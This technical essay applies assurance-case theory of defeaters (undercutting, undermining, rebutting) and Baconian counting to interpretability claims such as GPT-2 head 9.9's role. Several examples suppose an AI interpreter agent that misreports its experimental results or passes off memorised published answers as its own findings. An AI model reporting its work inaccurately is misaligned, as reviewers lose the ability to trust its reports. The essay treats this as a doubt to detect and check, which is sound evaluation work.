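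Safety engineers' examples contain this ambiguity too. Goodenough words his evidence as analysis results "showing no statically detectable coding errors" and treats an overlooked error as an undermining defeater. That is right if the phrase describes the code, but if it describes the tool's output, the evidence is true and the overlooked error is an undercutting defeater. Similarly, Goodenough and colleagues list "the test results are not for the current system" as an undermining defeater. But the test may well have succeeded on an older version, so the evidence statement is false only if it says the test was run on the current version.

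Rewording the evidence doesn't remove the doubt. If an author put "the agent reported that" before every finding, almost nobody could dispute the evidence, but the argument would then need an extra rule that the agent's reports are usually accurate. It is better to write down both steps. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, Robin Bloomfield, Kate Netkachova and John Rushby separate a claim about what somebody measured from a claim about what the measurement means. In one of their examples, the measured claim is that a set of tests meets a strict standard for exercising the decisions in a program, and the useful claim is that the program has no unreachable code. For head 9.9, the first step would go from the agent's report to the attention weights, and the second from the weights to the head's role.

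### Three questions

Once the claim and the evidence statement have a fixed wording, three questions are enough to classify a discovery:

1. Is it a reason to think that the evidence statement is false? If so, it undermines.
2. If the evidence statement is true, does the discovery explain how the claim could still be false? If so, it undercuts.
3. Is it a reason to think that the claim is false? If so, it rebuts.

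There is one question for each thing that a defeater can attack, and a discovery can get more than one yes.

The question about undercutting needs some care, because the claim in a defeasible argument could always be false. What matters is whether the discovery makes the evidence less able to tell a true claim from a false one. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby use a measure for this that is named after the statistician I. J. Good. With $E$ for the evidence and $C$ for the claim, it is

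$$\log\frac{P(E\mid C)}{P(E\mid \neg C)}$$

Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of describing a head as copying names if the head does so, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 9, and its logarithm is well above 0. If we learn that the agent has a 90% chance of giving this description whatever the head does, the ratio becomes 1 and its logarithm 0. The description is then no evidence either way, which is complete undercutting. A rebutting defeater is a finding whose own log likelihood ratio is negative, because the finding is more likely if the claim is false.

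### A remembered answer

Haklay and colleagues' agent ran on a model that had memorised the published account of the indirect-object circuit. Whether this memorisation is a defeater, and of what kind, depends on the argument.

Consider the claim that an agent can work out a head's role from experiments. If the evidence is that the agent's descriptions match the published ones, the possibility that it remembered those descriptions undercuts the inference, because memory could have produced the match. If the evidence is instead that the agent derived its descriptions from its experiments, the same possibility undermines the evidence, because it is a reason to think the evidence is false.

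The claim that head 9.9 copies names is different because it is about the head itself. If the tools really returned the attention weights, logit-lens probabilities and patching results, those figures support the claim, and a reader can draw the inference without the agent. What the agent remembered then matters only if it also influenced which experiments the agent ran or reported.

But a reviewer might have no figures and rely only on the agent's conclusion. If the agent remembered the description from published work, the reviewer loses one reason to believe the conclusion but gains another, because the description has whatever support that work gives it. The reviewer shouldn't count that support twice, once as the work of Wang and colleagues and again as the agent's independent finding.

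### Narrow prompts

Goodenough uses poorly chosen tests to illustrate undermining and undercutting defeaters. If the evidence statement says that engineers drew the tests at random from the situations the system will meet in use, doubts about how they chose the tests are undermining. The possibility that the tests missed important conditions is undercutting if the argument infers from success on the tests that the system works.

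The same choice arises for head 2.6 in Pythia-160M, which earlier researchers called a previous-token head. Suppose the evidence is that the head attends mainly to the previous token in sentences from the indirect-object task. The narrow range of sentences undercuts the inference that the head does the same in ordinary text. If the evidence statement described those sentences as typical text, their narrowness would undermine that statement.

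The 42% figure that Haklay and colleagues found on broader text rebuts the general claim, so somebody who knows it should reject the claim that the head is a previous-token head in ordinary text. Somebody who knew only that the prompts were narrow should have suspended judgement, because narrowness alone is no reason to think that the head behaves differently elsewhere. The narrowness of the prompts doesn't defeat a claim limited to the task.

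### The best of 15 runs

An AI interpreter can give a different answer each time it runs, so anyone who reports a single run has to choose which one to report. Haklay and colleagues ran the component analysis three times for each task and sorted the results of each run into groups five times, giving 15 groupings per task. They scored each grouping by how interchangeable the heads within a group were. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the best grouping from the one-pass system, which describes each head without choosing its own experiments, scored 0.21, the same as the experts' grouping. The one-pass system's average was −0.08.

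Haklay and colleagues report both figures. Suppose that somebody had published only the best one, as evidence that the system groups heads as well as experts do. "A grouping by the system scored 0.21" would be true, and the selection would undercut the inference, because a much worse system can also have one good run. If the 15 scores were independent and normally distributed, with the reported spread of 0.13 as their standard deviation, the best would on average be about 1.74 standard deviations above the mean:

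$$-0.08 + 1.74 \times 0.13 \approx 0.15$$

The scores aren't fully independent, because each analysis produced five, but the calculation shows how much selection alone can raise a result. The exact tie with the experts could be a coincidence, or that run may have reproduced the published groups from memory.

The effect is larger across all five tasks that Haklay and colleagues scored this way. The better of the two AI systems' best runs matched or beat the experts on four of them. On acronyms, for example, both systems' best runs scored 0.30, against 0.16 for the experts. Neither system's average score beat the experts on any task, and the one-pass system tied with them on one.

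Learning that a figure is the best of 15 only undercuts the claim it supports, but learning that the average was −0.08 also rebuts the claim, because the average is a direct reason to think that the system doesn't usually do as well as experts. A reader who opens the full table of results gets both kinds of defeater at once.

Haklay and colleagues suggest that people could use the score to choose the most coherent of several groupings. Selection is harmless if the claim is only that this grouping is as coherent as the experts', because its score is direct evidence for that and the other 14 runs hardly matter. The main remaining doubt is whether the grouping would score as well on sentences other than the 40 used to calculate its score.

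The table applies the three questions to each discovery. Haklay and colleagues measured the rebutting findings for narrow prompts and the best run, while the other two are hypothetical.

| Discovery | Claim | It undercuts if the evidence statement is | It undermines if the evidence statement is | A finding that would rebut the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent often misreports results. | Head 9.9 copies the recipient's name. | The agent reported high attention to the name. | The head gave high attention to the name. | In a re-run, the head's output does not favour the name. |
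| The agent remembered the answer. | The agent can work out a head's role from experiments. | Its descriptions match the published ones. | It derived its descriptions from experiments. | It fails on circuits that nobody has published. |
| The prompts were too narrow. | Head 2.6 is a previous-token head in ordinary text. | It attends to the previous token in the task's sentences. | It attends to the previous token in a representative sample of text. | The previous token comes first in only 42% of broader examples. |
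| Only the best run was reported. | The one-pass system groups heads as well as experts do. | One of its groupings scored 0.21. | Its groupings typically score 0.21. | Its average score is −0.08. |

### Defeaters without types

Not all safety engineers sort defeaters this way. Assurance 2.0 is a method in which the finished argument should come close to a logical proof. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby let a defeater point to any part of such an argument, and it can be as vague as "I think there's something missing here". Somebody has to judge that the doubt affects that part, but after that its content plays little role in the logic.

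Their system gives each claim one of three values: true, false or unsupported. A claim becomes unsupported if a doubt affecting it is unresolved or turns out to be justified. A justified doubt doesn't make the claim false, because the defeater may not be the claim's exact opposite. The only exception is what they call an exact defeater, which states the negation of a claim that has no supporting argument. If an exact defeater is true, the claim is false. They call all other defeaters exploratory.

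This keeps one distinction from the older scheme. An exact defeater resembles a rebutting defeater in the strict sense used by Goodenough and colleagues, while undercutting and undermining defeaters both leave a claim unsupported. A weaker rebuttal, such as the average of −0.08, could serve as counter-evidence in the argument. If it were strong enough, the claim would become false.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) need little of the theory of defeat in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*. They explain that philosophers and AI researchers developed the theory to work out what to believe when some of the information conflicts, whereas engineers don't want to conclude anything from an argument with an open defeater. Engineers want to know how much of the argument the defeater puts in question, so that somebody can resolve it before the assurance case is finished.

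That is a good reason for leaving the kinds out of the logic, but Bloomfield and Rushby's diagrams still show where each defeater attaches, and they describe the three kinds by the part of the argument that each one challenges. A defeater attached to a piece of evidence is therefore probably undermining, even if nobody labels it. The location is less informative when a vague doubt is attached to a claim, because the fault could be in anything below that claim.

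### Whether undercutting works alone

Philosophers disagree even about whether undercutting and rebutting defeaters work in the same way. Pollock thought that both are reasons to believe something. On his view, a rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the conclusion is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to believe that the evidence could exist even if the conclusion were false.

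Sturgeon, in *Undercutting Defeat & Edgington's Burglar*, argues that distrust of a source undercuts a belief only when the person also thinks the belief came from that source, a condition that does not apply to rebutting defeaters. His example is a person who tastes some milk and judges that it is fresh. Her judgement depends more on smell than on taste, but she believes that smell plays no part. Someone she trusts then tells her that she is having random hallucinations of smell. On Pollock's account this should undercut her judgement, yet it seems reasonable for her to keep it, because she thinks it came from taste.

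He thinks philosophers missed this because people nearly always keep track of where their beliefs come from. His example, taken from an unpublished paper by Dorothy Edgington, is a burglar who expects, before looking at a house, to break in if it has no alarm and to leave if it has one. After looking and seeming to see an alarm, the burglar expects to leave whether or not the alarm is real, because looking has already produced the belief that there is one. To reason like this, the burglar must have registered that the belief came from looking.

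Melis (2014), in *Understanding Undermining Defeat*, also holds that undercutting makes people reflect on how they formed a belief, while rebutting need not. (He calls undercutting defeaters "underminers", a term safety engineers use differently.) Casullo, in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, rejects Sturgeon's criticisms of Pollock and the conclusion that the two kinds of defeater work in fundamentally different ways. Tiozzo (2024), in *Dualism about undercutting defeat*, argues that whether they do depends on what is being defeated, because a belief can fail to be rational in more than one way.

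McGrath's position is the most useful for assurance cases. He agrees with Sturgeon about the milk, where the belief comes straight from experience, but not about beliefs inferred from other beliefs. Suppose 87% of a random sample of Texans tell a pollster they will vote Republican, and the pollster infers that roughly 87% of all Texans will. The pollster then learns that the respondents chose their answers by flipping a coin. This defeats the inference even if the pollster has no view about what the forecast is based on. McGrath thinks Sturgeon has found a separate kind, higher-order defeat, in which someone has reason to think their belief has an unreliable basis, whatever its basis really is.

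An assurance case states its evidence, so a reviewer can see that a shortcut in the test passages makes a label's score weaker evidence for the label, without knowing how anyone came to believe the label. An agent's report, however, may cite experiments when the agent's description came mostly from memory. If the experiments turn out to be faulty, the written argument fails, but the description may be no less reliable than before.

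### What the kinds are for

The main benefit of classifying a defeater is knowing which repair to try. An undermining defeater calls for a better measurement, an undercutting one for different evidence or a narrower claim, and a rebutting one usually for a changed claim. A wrong classification can waste a lot of work. Rerunning the agent on the indirect-object circuit would not solve the memory problem, because the agent would still remember the answer, and repeating the narrow prompts a thousand times would only make the figure for those prompts more precise. With the missing start-of-text token, by contrast, the measurement itself was wrong, and no change to the inference rule would have fixed it.

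Classifying a defeater requires first agreeing on the exact wording of the claim and the evidence, which many interpretability reports don't state clearly enough. That agreement is worth reaching anyway, but arguing afterwards about the kind of defeater often isn't worthwhile. If one reviewer calls the best-run figure an undercutting defeater and another calls it an undermining one, they have probably worded the evidence differently, and both should ask for the other 14 scores.

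## How each kind of defeater changes confidence and what removes it

An invented example shows how much each kind of defeater can lower confidence in a feature label. Suppose that half of a pipeline's labels are right, that grades are either high or low, and that the scorer gives high grades to 90% of right labels and 10% of wrong ones. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that a label with a high grade is right:

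$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{high}) = \frac{0.5\times 0.9}{0.5\times 0.9+0.5\times 0.1} = 0.90$$

A reviewer then makes one of three discoveries about the label.

| Discovery | Kind | Effect on the calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scorer can exploit a shortcut, so 85% of wrong labels also get high grades. | Undercutting | 0.1 becomes 0.85 | 0.51 |
| The grade belongs to a different feature. | Undermining | The grade drops out | 0.50 |
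| The feature ignores text that fits the label, which is 20 times as common with wrong labels as with right ones. | Rebutting | Odds of 9 to 1 become 9 to 20 | 0.31 |

The undercutting and undermining defeaters have almost the same effect here. Both remove the support the grade provided, so confidence returns to about where it started. Only the rebutting defeater makes the label more likely to be wrong than right, and even then the high grade counts in the label's favour. If that grade also turned out to belong to a different feature, confidence would fall to 0.05, so a reviewer who has found a counterexample still has a reason to check the original evidence.

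An undermining defeater can reverse the evidence as well as cancel it. Suppose the grade was for the right feature but somebody copied it wrongly, and the true grade was low. Only 10% of right labels get low grades, compared with 90% of wrong ones, so confidence falls to 0.10. A suspicion lowers confidence much less. If there is a 10% chance that the grade belongs to another feature, confidence is 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.50, or 0.86.

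Eliminating a defeater has different effects too. A reviewer who thinks it equally likely that the scorer has a shortcut or doesn't should expect 47.5% of wrong labels to get high grades, which gives a confidence of 0.65. Ruling out the shortcut raises this to 0.90 but no further, because the grade was never worth more than that. Surviving an attempted rebuttal can take confidence higher. If 60% of wrong labels and 3% of right ones fail a test, a label that passes has odds of

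$$9 \times \frac{0.97}{0.40} \approx 21.8$$

or a probability of 0.96.

### The Baconian count

Nobody knows these rates for real labels. Goodenough and colleagues avoid needing them by counting how many of the identified defeaters have been eliminated. Their example is a program with four blocks of code and the claim that no block contains an egregious error, meaning one that makes the program fail every time it reaches the error. A single test runs blocks 1, 2 and 4 successfully.

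Each of the four blocks has one rebutting defeater, that it contains an egregious error. The test eliminates three of these, so the count is 3/4. The inference rule is that if every block has run successfully at least once, no block contains an egregious error. This follows from the definition, so a proof eliminates the only undercutting defeater, and the count is 1/1. Three undermining defeaters remain: the method for judging the test may be unreliable, the results may come from another version of the program, and the record of which blocks ran may be wrong. Nobody has addressed these, so the count is 0/3. The total is 4/8.

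The fraction 4/8 isn't reduced to 1/2, because 1/2 would mean that there were only two defeaters and one remained. 0/8 would mean that nobody had eliminated any of the defeaters, not that the claim was false. Once a defeater is eliminated, more evidence against it doesn't change the count, so if 15,000 successful tests are enough to eliminate it, 30,000 give the same fraction.

Goodenough and colleagues compare the count with an ordinary probability. If each block has a one in a thousand chance of containing an egregious error, the program has a 0.996 chance of having none before the test and a 0.999 chance after it. The count for rebutting defeaters rises from 0/4 to 3/4, which they find a more insightful account of what the test achieved. That is a fair point about the test, but someone deciding whether to use the program would also want to know that errors were unlikely from the start.

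The total also doesn't show how the doubts depend on each other. The same test eliminated three rebutting defeaters, but nobody has checked the record of which blocks it ran. If that record is wrong, some of those defeaters will return.

### A tally for head 9.9

The same method applies to the claim that head 9.9 in GPT-2 small copies the recipient's name to the end of the sentence. The table lists seven defeaters and compares what the AI agent's report settles with what earlier work by Wang and colleagues adds. A fuller review would probably find more defeaters.

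| Kind | Defeater | Agent's report alone | With the earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The head passes on the name's position, not the name. | Open | Eliminated: a name that the head attends to is nearly always among its top five predictions. |
| Rebutting | The head affects the answer only through later heads. | Open | Eliminated: replacing only its direct effect sharply reduced the preference for the right name. |
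| Undercutting | The head copies any name that appears once, whether or not it is the recipient's. | Open | Open |
| Undercutting | The agent's few sentences were unusually favourable. | Open | Eliminated: the name movers' attention to the recipient's name averaged 0.59 on the task. |
| Undercutting | Replacing the head's output activates a path that is normally dormant. | Open | Open |
| Undermining | The attention figures are too high because the tool leaves out the first token. | Open | Eliminated by using the 0.59 average as the evidence instead. |
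| Undermining | The agent misreported the fall in the right name's probability. | Open | Open |
| **Total** | | **0/7** | **4/7** |

The agent's report can't settle the first doubt, because its logit-lens result conflicts with its conclusion about the head. Including the earlier work, the counts are 2/2 for rebutting defeaters, 1/3 for undercutting defeaters and 1/2 for undermining defeaters.

The doubt about names that appear once is probably justified, because the name movers copy whichever name is left after other heads have discarded the repeated one. The simplest response is to claim only that head 9.9 copies the unrepeated name in sentences of this pattern. This narrower claim removes the defeater and brings the count to 4/6 without another experiment. A log from the program that ran the agent's experiments could settle the doubt about misreporting and bring the count to 5/6.

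### Objections to counting

The tally gives the same weight to a doubt that is probably justified and to the remote possibility of a dormant path. Goodenough and colleagues acknowledge this problem. In their example about Harry's citizenship, it may be more likely that his parents were aliens than that he renounced his citizenship, yet each possibility counts as one defeater.

Goodenough and colleagues also acknowledge that the count depends on how the argument is divided, and they conclude that counts from different arguments cannot be compared. Their four-block program has only two possible paths from start to finish. If the claim is that neither path contains an egregious error, the same test eliminates one defeater out of two, so the count is 1/2 instead of 3/4. One part of the program remains untested either way. For head 9.9, dividing the doubt about misreporting into separate doubts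 about attention, the logit lens and patching would change the count from 4/7 to 4/9.

Methods that calculate a probability have similar problems. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve such methods and found cases where nine of them gave implausible results. For two of the others, they found no worked example they could reproduce. The twelve did not include the Baconian count.

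In one case, Graydon and Holloway examined an argument that a system is safe because its developers have dealt with 21 hazards. They made the evidence about one hazard almost worthless by reducing its rated sufficiency from 0.80 to 0.05. The calculated support for the system's safety fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, because good evidence about the other hazards masked the problem. They then merged 19 of the other hazards into one, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and the calculated support fell to 0.08.

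A count would at least show that one hazard remained open, but the merger would also change it from 20/21 to 2/3. Graydon and Holloway's broader concern is that a number can look more rigorous than the judgements behind it. They found little evidence that any of the methods was accurate enough for deciding whether to put a system into service. The best evidence they found was an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts.

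Goodenough and colleagues answer the problem of likelihood by putting the probability in the claim, for example that a system is safe with 99.99% probability, and then counting the doubts about that claim. This works if somebody can justify the figure, which is still difficult for feature labels.

Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, found that the 19 practitioners he interviewed were critical of numerical methods and preferred reviews, checklists and explicit defeaters. He also distinguishes three views of what resolving a defeater achieves. On the eliminative view, resolving a defeater adds to belief in the claim, and belief could in principle reach its maximum without any direct support. On the deductive view, resolving it only restores the belief that the defeater took away. On the strict view, any unresolved defeater defeats the claim completely, however much other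 support the claim has.

The invented example suggests that the deductive view is right about undercutting defeaters, since ruling out the shortcut only restored the value of the grade. The eliminative view fits rebutting defeaters better, because a label gains support when it passes a test it could have failed. The strict view would reject the claim about head 9.9 until someone resolved all seven doubts, which seems excessive for a research finding but might be reasonable where a mistake could kill people.

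Diemert also wants any numerical method to give defeaters different weights. He demonstrates this with an argument that a car's adaptive cruise control doesn't make the car less safe when it is disengaged. With his chosen weights, the calculation simplifies to

$$\text{belief} = 0.78\,(1-0.5d)(1-0.2u)$$

Here $d$ is the belief that a hardware interlock could fail, $u$ is the belief that the system affects the car in some unknown way, and 0.78 reflects an inspection of the code. Diemert sets $u$ to 0.2 directly and calculates $d$ as 0.2 from his rating of the evidence that the interlock is unlikely to fail, which gives an overall belief of 0.67. Eliminating the doubt about the interlock would raise this to 0.75, but eliminating the doubt about unknown effects would raise it only to 0.70. A Baconian count would increase by one in either case.

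Choosing the weights still takes judgement, and Diemert found it difficult. He also found that belief tends to shrink as an argument gets larger, because the method multiplies more numbers below 1. His own method, Certus, lets people express belief in phrases such as "very high" and has explicit rules for combining them. This makes the judgements easier to state and discuss, but not necessarily more accurate.

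### Faults that affect thousands of labels

A rebutting defeater often concerns a single label. If a feature labelled as negative contractions doesn't activate on "won't", that doesn't show whether another feature's label is right. A fault in a shared pipeline can affect every label the pipeline produced. For example, a program that marks tokens in a way that gives away the answers does so for every feature it tests. But a garbled passage might undermine only one score, and a large test could rebut a general claim about thousands of labels.

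In the invented example, a thousand labels with high grades should include about 100 wrong ones. If the scorer has the shortcut, about 490 of them are wrong, but an individual label looks the same in either case. Checking for the shortcut is therefore far more useful than checking one label.

When a claim rests on several lower claims, Goodenough and colleagues count each distinct defeater once. This is the union rule. Suppose that people have eliminated $i$ of $m$ defeaters for one lower claim and $j$ of $n$ for another, and $k$ of the $p$ defeaters that apply only to the higher claim. The total then lies between

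$$\frac{\max(i,j)+k}{\max(m,n)+p} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{i+j+k}{m+n+p}$$

The left-hand figure applies if one claim's defeaters include all of the other's, and the right-hand figure if they have none in common.

If a thousand labels each have one defeater of their own and all share two others, a label-by-label list has 3,000 entries but only 1,002 different defeaters. The union rule counts each shared defeater once, which is correct because a single check can remove it. But if reviewers have eliminated every individual defeater and neither of the shared ones, the count is 1,000/1,002, which looks nearly complete even though every label still has two open defeaters. A report of the count should therefore also state how many labels each open defeater affects.

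### Agreement among AI explainers

It may seem reassuring if several AI explainers describe a feature in the same way. How reassuring it should be depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose that a proposed label has an even chance of being right, and that each of three explainers would choose it 80% of the time if it were right and 20% of the time if it were wrong. If their mistakes are independent, agreement among all three raises the probability that the label is right to 0.98. Now suppose that 10% of the wrong labels come from features that mislead all three in the same way. The probability is then

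$$\frac{0.8^3}{0.8^3 + 0.1 + 0.9\times 0.2^3} \approx 0.83$$

With a single explainer, the probability would have been 0.74, so the other two added only 0.09. If the explainers' mistakes had been independent, the other two would have raised the probability from 0.80 to 0.98.

DECODE, a system by Kim and colleagues that compares labels from three explainers, gives some evidence of shared faults. Three interpretability researchers used it to assess 16,384 features from one SAE for Gemma-2-9B. They classed 45% to 51% as well explained. Most of the rest seemed to respond to examples with no coherent pattern, which is a fault in the SAE rather than in the explainers. All three explainers describe the same SAE's features, so replacing or adding an explainer would not fix that fault.

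The exact proportions are uncertain because each researcher judged only about a hundred features directly and a classifier extended their judgements to the others, often inaccurately. Kim and colleagues also compared the results with an automatic rule that used scores and feature similarity but no human judgement. On 233 features that one author had judged with a language model's help, the rule classed 58% of the incoherent features as well explained. The researchers identified 67% to 87% of the incoherent features but recognised fewer of the well-explained ones than the rule did.

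Some faults don't show up in the labels, even when each label is accurate. One feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own feature. The explainers could agree on both labels and still miss this arbitrary gap. One of the researchers found it by comparing the two features.

Agreement among explainers can also influence the people checking it. One researcher usually read the explainers' shared description before looking at the examples. For one feature, the description was "missing". The researcher found few matches and rejected it, then later noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted it. Kim and colleagues recommend looking at the examples first.

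Combining the three researchers' judgements improved the results considerably, mainly because more features then had a direct human judgement. This wider coverage produced a net gain of 158 correct classifications, compared with nine from majority votes, although the researchers had overlapped on only 33 features. The study did not test whether agreement among the AI explainers predicts that a label is right. Such agreement is a reasonable way to remove the doubt that a label reflects one explainer's odd habit, but it does little about doubts concerning the SAE, the example texts or errors that language models share.

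### Remedies for each kind

The table gives the usual remedy for each kind of defeater, and its last column continues the invented example.

| Kind | Usual remedy | Example | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | Narrow or withdraw the claim. | Change "negative contractions" to "the word 'can't'". | The new label needs its own evidence. |
| Undercutting | Add a control that restores the inference. | Grade the label on passages without the shortcut, and compare it with shuffled labels. | 0.90 if only 10% of wrong labels now get high grades |
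| Undermining | Re-run the experiment correctly. | Grade the label on the right feature. | 0.90 if the grade is high, 0.10 if it is low |

Goodenough and colleagues illustrate a rebutting defeater with a system that sometimes fails at low temperatures. Its developers can fix the system or claim only that it works reliably above freezing. An interpreter's finding describes an existing model, and changing that model would not make the finding true of the original, so the claim has to change instead. The narrower claim then needs a test on new text, because someone can always find a label that fits the examples already seen. It may also be too narrow for its purpose.

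A control for an undercutting defeater may only partly restore the inference. If it reduces the share of wrong labels that get high grades from 85% to 30%, confidence rises from 0.51 to 0.75. Chen's test on ordinary web text, which removed the position cue, was a control of this type.

A re-run like MechEvalAgent's helps against an undermining defeater only if it removes the suspected fault. If a re-run is impossible, perhaps because the code or model is no longer available, the evidence should be dropped from the argument.

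### Doubts about the reply

Another way to remove a defeater is to defeat it in turn. Removing GPT-2 small's three name mover heads hardly changed its answers, which seemed to rebut the claim that those heads mattered, until researchers found that other heads had taken over. In the invented example, the rebutting evidence was 20 times as common with wrong labels as with right ones, which lowered confidence from 0.90 to 0.31. A reply showing that the evidence was equally common with both would return confidence to 0.90. If the reply showed instead that the evidence was 10 times as common with wrong labels, confidence would rise only to 0.47.

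The reply can have defeaters as well. Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* with the claim that it will snow in Vancouver tomorrow. One doubt is that there won't be enough moisture, and the reply is that a storm is approaching over the Pacific. But the wind might change, or the storm might not reach the city. The argument offers evidence against both possibilities, but each piece of evidence has a further unresolved doubt.

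Diemert and colleagues mark these last doubts as residual, meaning that people accept them without further argument, and say that real systems almost always have some. Accepting a doubt doesn't eliminate it, so it shouldn't increase the Baconian count. The possible dormant path for head 9.9 is a small doubt, so people could reasonably accept it and keep it on record while the count stays at 5/6.

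The acceptable level of residual doubt depends on what people will do with the claim. A researcher choosing which heads to study next can tolerate more doubt than a company deciding whether to release a model. Diemert, who prepares assurance cases professionally, reports that the doubts recorded in one such case delayed the opening of a high-risk piece of infrastructure.

Diemert and colleagues also suggest planning for evidence that isn't available yet. In their example of a sorting program, code inspection and tests give moderate confidence that the program has no defects, and a formal proof would raise that confidence to high. A feature label could have a similar plan. Good scores on new text would justify using the label to search for interesting features, but only a successful intervention on the model would justify using it in a safety argument.

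### Deciding which doubts to tackle first

An assurance case can have more unresolved defeaters than anyone has time to investigate. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) propose ranking them by how much each could reduce confidence in the main claim, how much it could damage the argument's logic, how likely it is to be justified, and how much effort it would take to resolve.

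For head 9.9, the doubt about names that appear only once should come first. It is probably justified, it affects what the claim means, and a few new sentences could test it. Checking the agent's figures against a log also takes little effort. The dormant path is less likely and harder to investigate, so it can wait. When many findings come from one pipeline, shared faults should get priority under the first factor, because each of them affects so much of the argument.

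Barrett and colleagues also show how small doubts about the parts of an argument add up. They examined part of an argument that an AI system lacks the ability to help with serious cyberattacks. To have 95% confidence in the overall claim, they needed 99.3% confidence in each of the argument's seven components, assuming that the components are independent and that the claim needs all of them. Under the same assumptions, a claim that rests on seven interpretability findings, each held with 90% confidence, would have a confidence of only 48%. Several independent arguments for the same claim could raise confidence in it.

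Barrett and colleagues suggest estimating the probabilities with a panel of language models instead of human experts. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but the models could share errors, just as AI explainers can.

### Keeping a record

People need to know later which doubts were raised and why they were dismissed. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and presents a standard form for this purpose. The form records what the defeater challenges, why it matters, who identified it, when and where it applies, and how people have responded. It also includes a version number and a status, such as open, mitigated or residual.

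One of their examples is a drone that combines several sensors to detect obstacles. The safety argument relied on the assumption that combining the sensors would make detection more reliable, but when they were badly calibrated, combining them amplified their shared errors. The card records this assumption, the conditions that cause the problem, a partial solution and the remaining risk.

A missing start-of-text token made an SAE's features look strongly active on the first word of a passage. The form allows one defeater to challenge several parts of an argument, so a single card for this error could list every label from the affected run, and a reviewer could see all the labels it affects. Anyone who later used the same pipeline with another model could use the card to see what to check.

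Gohar and colleagues found that some published defeaters were too vague to help and amounted to little more than "unless it doesn't work". A form encourages people to be more specific, but the researchers have tried theirs on only two detailed cases and haven't yet studied how other people use it. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which people omit or misclassify doubts to make an argument look stronger. For example, omitting the three open defeaters for head 9.9 would change 4/7 to 4/4.
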